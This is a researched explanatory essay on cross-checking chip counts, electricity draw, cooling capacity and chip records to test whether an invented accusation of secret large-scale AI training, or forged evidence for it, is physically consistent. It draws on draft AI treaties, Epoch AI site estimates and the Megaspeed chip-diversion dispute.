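# Physical consistency among chips, power, cooling and staffing as a test for forged evidence of AI training

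## What an accusation of secret training commits the accuser to

A physical consistency check compares several kinds of evidence about one place to see whether they could all be true at the same time, much as auditors compare a company's reported sales with its stock and bank statements. The method suits the training of large AI models because training takes a lot of hardware, which needs electricity, cooling, cabling and staff in amounts that depend on one another. A government that wanted to frame a rival for secret training would have to fake evidence of at least one of these things, and the fake might not fit the rest.

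No such case involving a state is publicly known, so the example here is invented. Suppose one government accuses another of secretly training an AI model at a single industrial site, using 10^27 operations over 100 days on chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100. The accuser names the site, gives the dates and publishes some documents. The accused government denies everything.

### From operations to a building full of chips

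A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output falls from what the developers want, slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce that gap, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt to such development, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This definition covers even a small firm adapting somebody else's model to its own paperwork, so the invented accusation is serious because of the size of the alleged run.

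Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The accused state would therefore have used 200 to 250 times as much computation as either.

The figure of 10^27 is incomplete, though, until the accuser says what kind of operation it counts. Computers can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but twice as many 8-bit ones. In the invented case the accuser means 8-bit operations, and the same run would need twice as many chips if it meant 16-bit ones. An accuser who doesn't specify can double or halve the alleged hardware once critics start checking, so the type of operation is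 worth specifying early.

One H100 running at full speed would need about 16,000 years to perform 10^27 8-bit operations, so a developer would have to divide the work among many accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation) to finish in 100 days. Chips in real clusters average well below their top speed. If they run at 35% of it, the accusation implies that the developer used about 167,000 H100s.

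These chips have to exchange results constantly, because each round of adjustments depends on what all of them computed in the previous round. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research identifies this need for very fast links between chips as a distinguishing feature of large-scale training. It is also why the chips are usually put in one place, although this reason may be weakening. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the research behind that summary, warn that a state could spread a forbidden run over many modest sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. The invented run would need more than thirty such sites.

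A named-site claim is an accusation that gives the place and dates of the alleged training run. It is much easier to check than a claim that a state trained something somewhere. If the accuser later changes the claim to "several sites", it has made a new accusation, and its old evidence may no longer support it.

If the accusation is true as stated, then all of the following are true as well:

- About 167,000 H100s, or other accelerators of the same combined power, were at the site during those 100 days. Somebody made them, sold them and delivered them.
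- The servers and network equipment drew about 240 megawatts of electricity (their IT power), and the whole facility, with cooling and other building loads, drew 290 to 340 megawatts.
- Practically all of that electricity turned into heat, which the site had to release into the outside air or water.
- The accelerators had a network fast enough to let them work as one machine.
- Construction crews had finished the halls and the power supply before the first day, and technicians kept the place running until the last.
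- Somebody wrote the software, assembled the data and ended up with a trained model.

The last item leaves few physical traces, and a state could hide it on a handful of disks. The others are hard to hide or to separate. The draft treaty's definition of "AI hardware" reflects this by including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment along with the chips.

### Why a false accusation could become worth making

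Accusing a state of training a large model carries little weight unless such training is forbidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training computation. One is Scher and colleagues' draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

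| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | The invented run of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1,000 times the ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 100 times the ban |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | exactly at the ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | exactly at the ban |

Under the two looser proposals, the type of operation matters again, because 10^27 8-bit operations count as only 5 × 10^26 if a treaty converts them into 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their own draft by counting whichever figure is higher. Without such a rule, the accuser and the accused could agree on every physical fact and still dispute whether anyone broke the law.

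The accuser may not need to prove that a training run took place. Koopmanschap and Barten also list limits on processing speed of 10^19 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*. A site with 167,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10^20 a second even at 16-bit precision, so it exceeds both limits whatever it is used for. Scher and colleagues would go much further and ban any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Under rules like these, convincing evidence of the chips would be enough to prove a violation, so chip records would be a natural target for forgery.

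In Scher and colleagues' draft, unauthorised development above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft provides for short-notice inspections and a dispute process meant to prevent needless action. But the council that approves those inspections would at first consist of only the United States and China, so if one accused the other, the two of them would decide whether to approve an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to later research to determine what should trigger a response and how signatories should settle a dispute.

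No such agreement is in force in early December 2026, and none looks close. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not exist. Governments have since moved towards talks on AI but have not publicly discussed a cap on training. In September the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions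 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but include no figure for computation. As of September 2026, Britain had not signed an earlier, Finland-led declaration on human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

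Pressure for something stricter comes mostly from outside government. This summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that letter as the starting point for its own proposals. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) was still calling for an outright ban. Not everyone in the industry agrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), favours coordination with China on safety and laws that slow the most dangerous steps, but calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

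An accuser today would therefore be alleging something that no treaty forbids. American export rules, however, already limit which chips China may buy, and AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened them in November to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A false claim about hardware could therefore do damage now, whereas one about a training run would do most of its damage after a treaty with a threshold came into force, when there would be little time to work out how to judge it.

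### The cross-check and four separate questions

Chip records, electricity, heat, networking and staff are each a channel of evidence about a site. An investigator can cross-check two channels by working out what the second should show if the first is accurate, then checking whether it does. Suppose the accuser publishes delivery records for 167,000 H100s, but the grid operator's meters show the site drawing 40 megawatts. The records and the readings conflict, because 40 megawatts is too little to run that many chips at full load. The records may be false, somebody may have tampered with the meters, or the chips may have been delivered but never installed, and finding the cause takes further work.

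Scher and Thiergart describe a closely related test, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets inspectors verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The invented run needs about 400 million chip-hours, so an accused state with a trusted register could answer the charge by showing that fewer than that are unexplained. But it would have to have kept the register, and let outsiders verify it, before it was accused. Their report is also mainly concerned with a well-resourced state that breaks an agreement and hides the fact, whereas in the invented case the well-resourced adversary may be the accuser.

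People who argue over a disputed document tend to confuse four questions. Is the document authentic, meaning that it comes from the person or office it names? Is what it describes physically possible? Did the training run happen? Did the accuser lie?

Suppose the accuser in the invented case publishes two documents. The first is a genuine letter from the local grid company saying that the site receives 300 megawatts. The letter is wrong because a clerk copied the capacity of the power line instead of the load, which is really 30 megawatts. The second is an operations log that an intelligence officer made up. It has 167,000 accelerators drawing 240 megawatts for 100 days. All its figures agree with one another, and what it describes could have happened.

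Electronic records have the same problem. Under one proposal for tracking chips, each chip would report its location in a message signed with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart point out that a thief who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The false report would still carry a valid signature.

A cross-check most directly tests whether the described run is possible. If no honest reading of the channels makes them consistent, at least one piece of evidence is false or has been misunderstood. That can help expose a forgery and may refute the claim that the run took place as described, but it does not rule out secret training by the accused state. An intelligence service that had learned of a real run from a source it could not reveal might forge a clumsy paper to make the case in public. Critics could then correctly reject the paper but wrongly conclude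 that there was no run.

Whether the accuser lied depends on what its officials knew, which power figures can't show. Governments can pass on a forgery that they believe is genuine or have not checked, as the United States did in 2003 when it gave UN nuclear inspectors forged letters about uranium from Niger. Evidence of what the officials knew comes from the accuser's own files and from the people who handled the document before it became public.

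## Chips and electricity

The link between chips and electricity is the easiest one to calculate, because manufacturers publish both how fast a chip computes and how much power it draws. Three formulas lead from an alleged amount of computation to the load on a site's power lines:

- operations = chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × time
- IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

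Utilisation is the chips' average speed over the whole run as a share of their top speed. Server power per chip includes the accelerator and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and fans in the same box. The two power formulas come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by computing equipment outside the AI servers, and is based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for one type of server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity.

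### The invented run in megawatts

The alleged run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 at top speed performs 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so in that time it could perform about 1.7 × 10^22. The alleged 10^27 operations would therefore require about 58,500 chips running at top speed throughout, or about 167,000 at 35% utilisation.

Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, of which the accelerator accounts for 700. Multiplying 167,000 chips by 1,275 watts and then by 1.14 gives about 240 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has evidence of another value. This gives the range of 290 to 340 megawatts for the whole facility. A state without Google's experience of running data centres would probably be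 near the top of that range.

Over 100 days, the computing equipment alone would use about 580 gigawatt-hours and the whole facility 700 to 820, which is around what 70,000 American homes use in a year. Because that electricity has to be generated and is usually billed, its use should leave traces at the power company as well as at the site.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate computation from a known power supply. The 40 megawatts on the grid operator's meters in the earlier example could feed between 20,000 and 23,000 H100s at full power, and a cluster of that size would need two years or more to perform 10^27 operations. The accuser might reply that the site also has its own gas turbines, whose output a grid meter does not register. This is reasonable, since some data centres do run on their own generators, but investigators can then look for the turbines and their fuel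 supply.

Too little electricity is therefore much stronger evidence against a claimed training run than enough electricity is for it. If a site never drew more than 40 megawatts from any source, it did not perform the run on H100s. A draw of 340 megawatts is consistent with the run, but also with other industrial uses such as aluminium smelting.

Mistakes about units can look like forgery. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, double the figure above, because it assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. Epoch AI halves the number because, as far as it knows, most large training runs cannot use that shortcut. An accuser who used the data sheet's figure would calculate that a run needed half as many chips as it really did. Product names can also cause errors. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 accelerators, and a GB200 NVL72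 is a full rack of 36 superchips, or 72 accelerators. Epoch AI finds that when people in the industry write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 single B200s. A clerk who took the phrase to mean 50,000 superchips would double the count by mistake.

### How far each number can move

The 35% utilisation figure is the least certain number in the conversion from operations to chips. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model at 38 to 43% of the H100's top 16-bit speed. Top 8-bit speed is harder to approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* bases its own estimate of Chinese training on that figure. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 8-bit speed but slower links. At top speed,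 they would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in that many hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with further training, took about 4 × 10^24. So V3's utilisation was around 20%, or lower if ChinaTalk is right to suspect that DeepSeek under-reported its hours.

At 20% utilization, the invented run needs 292,000 H100s and 425 megawatts of IT power, while at 43% it needs 136,000 and about 200 megawatts. The accusation of "10^27 operations in 100 days" is therefore consistent with sites that differ in size by a factor of two. The 35% used in this example may be higher than the accused state's engineers could achieve.

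Utilisation can also mean the share of hours in which chips are busy. ChinaTalk uses the word this way when it assumes that training clusters run at 80% utilisation, but a busy chip can still run far below its top speed while it waits for data. Someone who put that 80% into the formula above would wrongly conclude that 73,000 H100s were enough.

Utilisation matters only for estimating the number of chips from the number of operations. If the accuser has published a chip count, the expected power follows from that count and the chip model, so a dispute about utilisation cannot explain a mismatch between the chip count and the metered power. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so the metered load will vary, but by much less than utilisation does.

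*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif et al., 2024) reports that an eight-chip H100 server training an image classifier and a language model never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating, even with the chips almost fully occupied. At that rate, the 167,000 chips would draw at most 200 megawatts, not 240. The test covered only one server. A real cluster also stops occasionally to save its progress or replace a broken part, so its average draw over 100 days would probably be lower still. Engineers nevertheless have to design the building for the rated maximum. An investigator should therefore expect the permits and transformers to correspond to about 240 megawatts of IT power and the meters to show roughly 200, and shouldn't treat the difference as suspicious.

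PUE adds a similar amount of uncertainty. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 increases facility power by 17%. Checking an energy bill requires the average PUE over the period, not the peak, and the averages vary more widely. Epoch AI cites 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025, 1.35 for a typical rented facility with H100s and 1.44 for a survey of sites above 30 megawatts. Given those figures and the servers' rated and measured draw, 167,000 H100s could use between 520 and 840 gigawatt-hours in 100 days.

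### Why the type of chip matters most

Analysts compare sites with different hardware by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. This measure doesn't show how much electricity the actual chips use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power and uses only Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska that has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and uses several generations of Google's own chips, called TPUs. Horinger draws 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Omaha draws 1.2.

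Power per H100-equivalent varies as much within Omaha as between the sites. Each of Omaha's three buildings has about 79 megawatts, but the first provides 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third, which probably opened this summer, 111,000. Newer chips do not always use less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 a sixth building at Horinger, with Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950 chips, will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

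Nvidia's GB200 systems fall towards the efficient end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, gives conversions that imply one B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the run would need around 66,000 B200s. Each is rated at 1,200 watts in a GB200. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for servers and other IT equipment, gives 2.1 kilowatts per chip, or about 140 megawatts for the cluster. As a rough check, BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam* reports that a planned campus in Indonesia will have 360 megawatts for up to 170,000 accelerators, which is also 2.1 kilowatts each. However, some of those accelerators will be later models, and the 360 megawatts may or may not include cooling.

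| Hardware for the invented run | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for the run | Whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 350 MW | 420 to 490 MW |
| H100, at rated power | 1.45 kW | 240 MW | 290 to 340 MW |
| Mixed TPUs, as at Omaha | 1.2 kW | 200 MW | 240 to 280 MW |
| B200 in GB200 systems | 0.8 kW | 140 MW | 165 to 195 MW |
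| Newest TPUs, as in Omaha's third building | 0.7 kW | 120 MW | 145 to 165 MW |

The most efficient hardware in the table needs a third of the power of the least efficient, a wider spread than any other factor produces. The site figures are estimates. Epoch AI mostly infers a site's power from its cooling equipment, works out which chips the owner is likely to have installed, and divides the power by what each chip needs. Its ratio for Horinger therefore largely restates the specifications of Ascend chips, and would be wrong if Huawei had secretly filled a hall with smuggled Nvidia hardware.

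The accuser therefore has a strong incentive to be vague. If the accusation specifies neither the chip nor the utilisation, the facility could have drawn anything between about 120 and 860 megawatts, and almost any industrial site of roughly the right size would be consistent with it. If the accusation specifies 167,000 H100s, the range narrows to 240 to 340 megawatts.

Suppose the accuser in the invented case has published delivery records for H100s, the meters then show 150 megawatts, and the accuser's officials explain that the site must have had newer chips. That roughly fits the electricity reading, but the run would then need 66,000 of the newer chips instead of 167,000 H100s, and the delivery records would be for chips it didn't use. The newer chips would also have to have gone on sale early enough to be installed before the first of the 100 days. Epoch AI allows about three months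 between a chip's sale and its use.

### Six honest estimates of one site

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for OpenAI and Oracle, gives some idea of how closely sources agree about a site when nobody is lying. Epoch AI has six sources for the total power capacity of each building there. Some are direct reports, and others are Epoch AI's own calculations from the cooling equipment or from the type and number of chips. The values range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147 after comparing them.

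The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest, in a case with extensive publicity, satellite images and company disclosures. That ratio is a first guess at the tolerance between these channels, the factor by which genuine evidence from two of them can differ without arousing suspicion. It's probably too small for a secretive state's facility. Epoch AI has adjusted its cooling model using sites where it had other evidence, so the estimates may agree better here than they would at an unfamiliar site. All six figures are estimates of capacity, so they leave out the further gap between the power a building could draw and the power it does draw.

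Still, 1.4 is small compared with the mismatches a careless forger would produce. The invented facility is equivalent in power to a little more than two Abilene buildings, at 147 megawatts each, while a 40-megawatt site is equivalent to about a quarter of one building.

### How many accelerators exist

An accuser also has to explain where the chips came from. This would be a powerful check if the world's supply were small and fully recorded, because the accused state's 167,000 H100s would have to be missing from someone else's total.

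Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk attributes about the same total to Epoch AI in that unit. Analysts have traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even the traced part is an estimate, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, as Epoch AI points out, and its accounts may not identify the final customer.

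The cluster in the accusation would be less than 1% of the world's chips and about 4% of those without a known owner. The global figures neither rule it out nor support it. Knowing who owns chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's database of data centres covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026 (uncertainty range 30 to 79%).

Cluster size is a better test for accusations about the past. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An accusation that dated the run to the summer of 2024 would imply that a state had secretly built the largest AI data centre in the world, but the same cluster would be well below the record this autumn.

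For a single country, analysts can attempt a second count. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China. A colleague who had not seen that total then estimated demand. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them. A dedicated pool for training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Dividing by 20%, the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, gives 2.8 million.

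The agreement with 2.7 million is at least partly luck. The 20% figure comes from conversations and other analysts' assumptions. If it were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk estimates that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000, which is more than the whole invented cluster. It also concedes that both totals could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

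In its demand estimate, ChinaTalk puts all the training done in China in a year at about 298 million H100-hours, and the invented run needs 400 million. If the accused state were China, its defenders could object that the alleged run is larger than everything else the country trains in a year. That would be a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it would not refute the charge. ChinaTalk built its total from the laboratories and workloads it knew of or could guess at, so the total would not include a secret run.

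Smuggling widens the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods started from cases known from indictments and journalism and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The other multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two distributions overlap heavily, but each spans a range equal to several clusters of the size alleged here. National chip counts are therefore too imprecise to expose a false claim about one building. Records of a particular company's chips can be much more precise, and one company's chips have been in dispute for more than a year.

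### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming group, rents out computing power from data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia. At the end of 2023 it had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as reported in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). More than half of the chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and that the United States bars from export to China.

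Nvidia's staff had meanwhile toured Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. They had not seen the other 50,000 chips that customs officers had recorded. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reported that American officials had also noticed that the imports were out of proportion to the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed.

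If about 80% of the uncounted chips were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, then by the formulas above they would need nearly 100 megawatts of IT power. Megaspeed's largest site by far, a campus in Malaysia run by Bridge Data Centres, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. If that figure is IT power, the campus had enough for 33,000 B200s or 47,000 H100s. So the uncounted chips, if installed and running in the region, would have filled a larger site than any Megaspeed was known to use.

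Nvidia replied that nothing was missing. It told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it found. Storage in warehouses would resolve the electricity problem, since boxed servers use no power. But Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment on that.

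Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. These may or may not be the same 50,000 chips. If they are, both sides could have been reporting honestly, because Nvidia would have accounted for every chip on an incomplete list, and an inventory check cannot reveal chips left off the list.

Delay may also account for part of the gap. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in November 2025, the last month in Bloomberg's count. Nvidia's staff could hardly have found those chips in racks when they toured the sites that autumn. If the total of 136,000 includes them, they make up about a third of the difference. But Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Washington has since let it send only parts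 and replacements. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. That is hard to reconcile with a ban in June, unless Nvidia was describing a conversation from before then.

It is not unusual for a company to have chips it cannot yet power. Amazon has been receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month, some of them at sites without electricity, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). An investigator who finds more chips than power in a company's records should therefore ask whether the extra chips are in storage before suspecting smuggling or forgery. The accuser in the invented accusation cannot use this explanation, because a training run needs its chips to be switched on.

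Governments have acted on the Megaspeed case without publicly resolving the count. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement of 16 November from the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and has since handed the criminal side to the Justice Department. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person in June 2025. The investigation may have been interrupted, according to a New York Times account relayed in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). The departments say that some of the press reports are inaccurate but do not say which.

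On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which in practice stops them buying American technology. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, although they judged that she had knowingly understated her role in the company. Singapore is still investigating the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

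The most concrete discovery so far is a single rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai. Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a data centre there with links to Megaspeed's founder (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). One of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Gigabyte says it sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, but Voltgrid News reports that nobody has confirmed how it got from there to China (*Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026).

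A rack of that type holds 72 chips, so even if it passed through Megaspeed, it would account for about one in 700 of the 50,000 in dispute. By early December, no government had publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China or where the 50,000 were. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

American prosecutors have used the same kind of reasoning against employees of Supermicro, a US server manufacturer. They allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Part of their argument, which Epoch AI quotes, is that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use what it ordered. An indictment is only an allegation, but this one shows that prosecutors may use a mismatch between chips and buildings as evidence when they also have testimony, messages or other evidence of where the goods went.

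Neither case involves a known attempt to frame anyone, but both show how chip records can disagree even when they are genuine. Import records, the manufacturer's sales list, an inspector's tally and a landlord's lease all cover the same goods, yet in Megaspeed's case they differed by a factor of 1.6. A gap of that size between chips and electricity might come only from a wrong guess about the chip model. Between two counts of the same chips it is large, because utilisation and PUE don't affect a count. A forger could also exploit a real gap like this by assigning the missing chips, on paper, to the site it wanted to accuse.

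Inspectors can visit the site to look for the chips, but a visit shows only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere. It also mentions cases in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. An accusation covering 100 days therefore requires records for all 100 days.

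Nvidia is developing a way to follow chips between visits. It intends to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States, and its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers 100,000 accelerators, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company has not said when the requirement will start. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to show that a chip supposedly in Malaysia was in Shanghai, but not to distinguish the accused state's alleged training site from an ordinary data centre in the next town.

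## Heat and cooling

The link between electricity and heat is the strictest in the test. Chips don't lift or manufacture anything, so practically all the electricity they use becomes heat, as does the electricity used by the fans, pumps and power supplies around them. An aluminium smelter, by contrast, stores much of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy. If the site in the invented accusation drew 290 to 340 megawatts for 100 days, it gave off 290 to 340 megawatts of heat throughout. It couldn't have stored the heat, because the halls would overheat within minutes if the cooling stopped. A megawatt of electricity produces the same amount of heat at any utilisation and in any chip, whether Huawei's or Nvidia's.

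However, an operator can choose where the heat goes, and some data centres sell it to nearby buildings. According to *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of the ATLAS particle physics experiment, heat exchangers can recapture 80% of the heat from computers, though this is practical only in reasonably well-populated areas. At that rate the invented site could pass on about 190 megawatts to a town and release the other 100 to 150 itself, but the town's pipes and heating bills would be evidence of the transfer. A site that generates its own electricity from gas gives off more heat than it uses in power, because turbines turn less than half of the fuel's energy into electricity.

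An investigator outside the site can't measure any of this directly. Satellites photograph the cooling equipment well, but inferring how much heat it removes takes several uncertain steps.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group makes the conversion. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, which usually stands beside the building or on its roof. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with rows of small fans (those at Stargate Abilene have 24 each), while cooling towers have a few large fans and cool water by letting some of it evaporate. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit, for which the images need a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model turns these measurements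 into a cooling capacity per unit. The rest is arithmetic:

- total cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units
- IT power = total cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies as well as servers, so it lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of cooling capacity from those numbers is 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute count as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, which assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C on each pass. The permitted flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 212 megawatts, which is within 1% of the estimate.

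At Omaha's 15 megawatts per fan, the invented site would need 20 to 23 fans in ten to twelve towers. With air-cooled chillers of one or two megawatts each, it would need a couple of hundred chillers. Either set of equipment would be easy to see from above.

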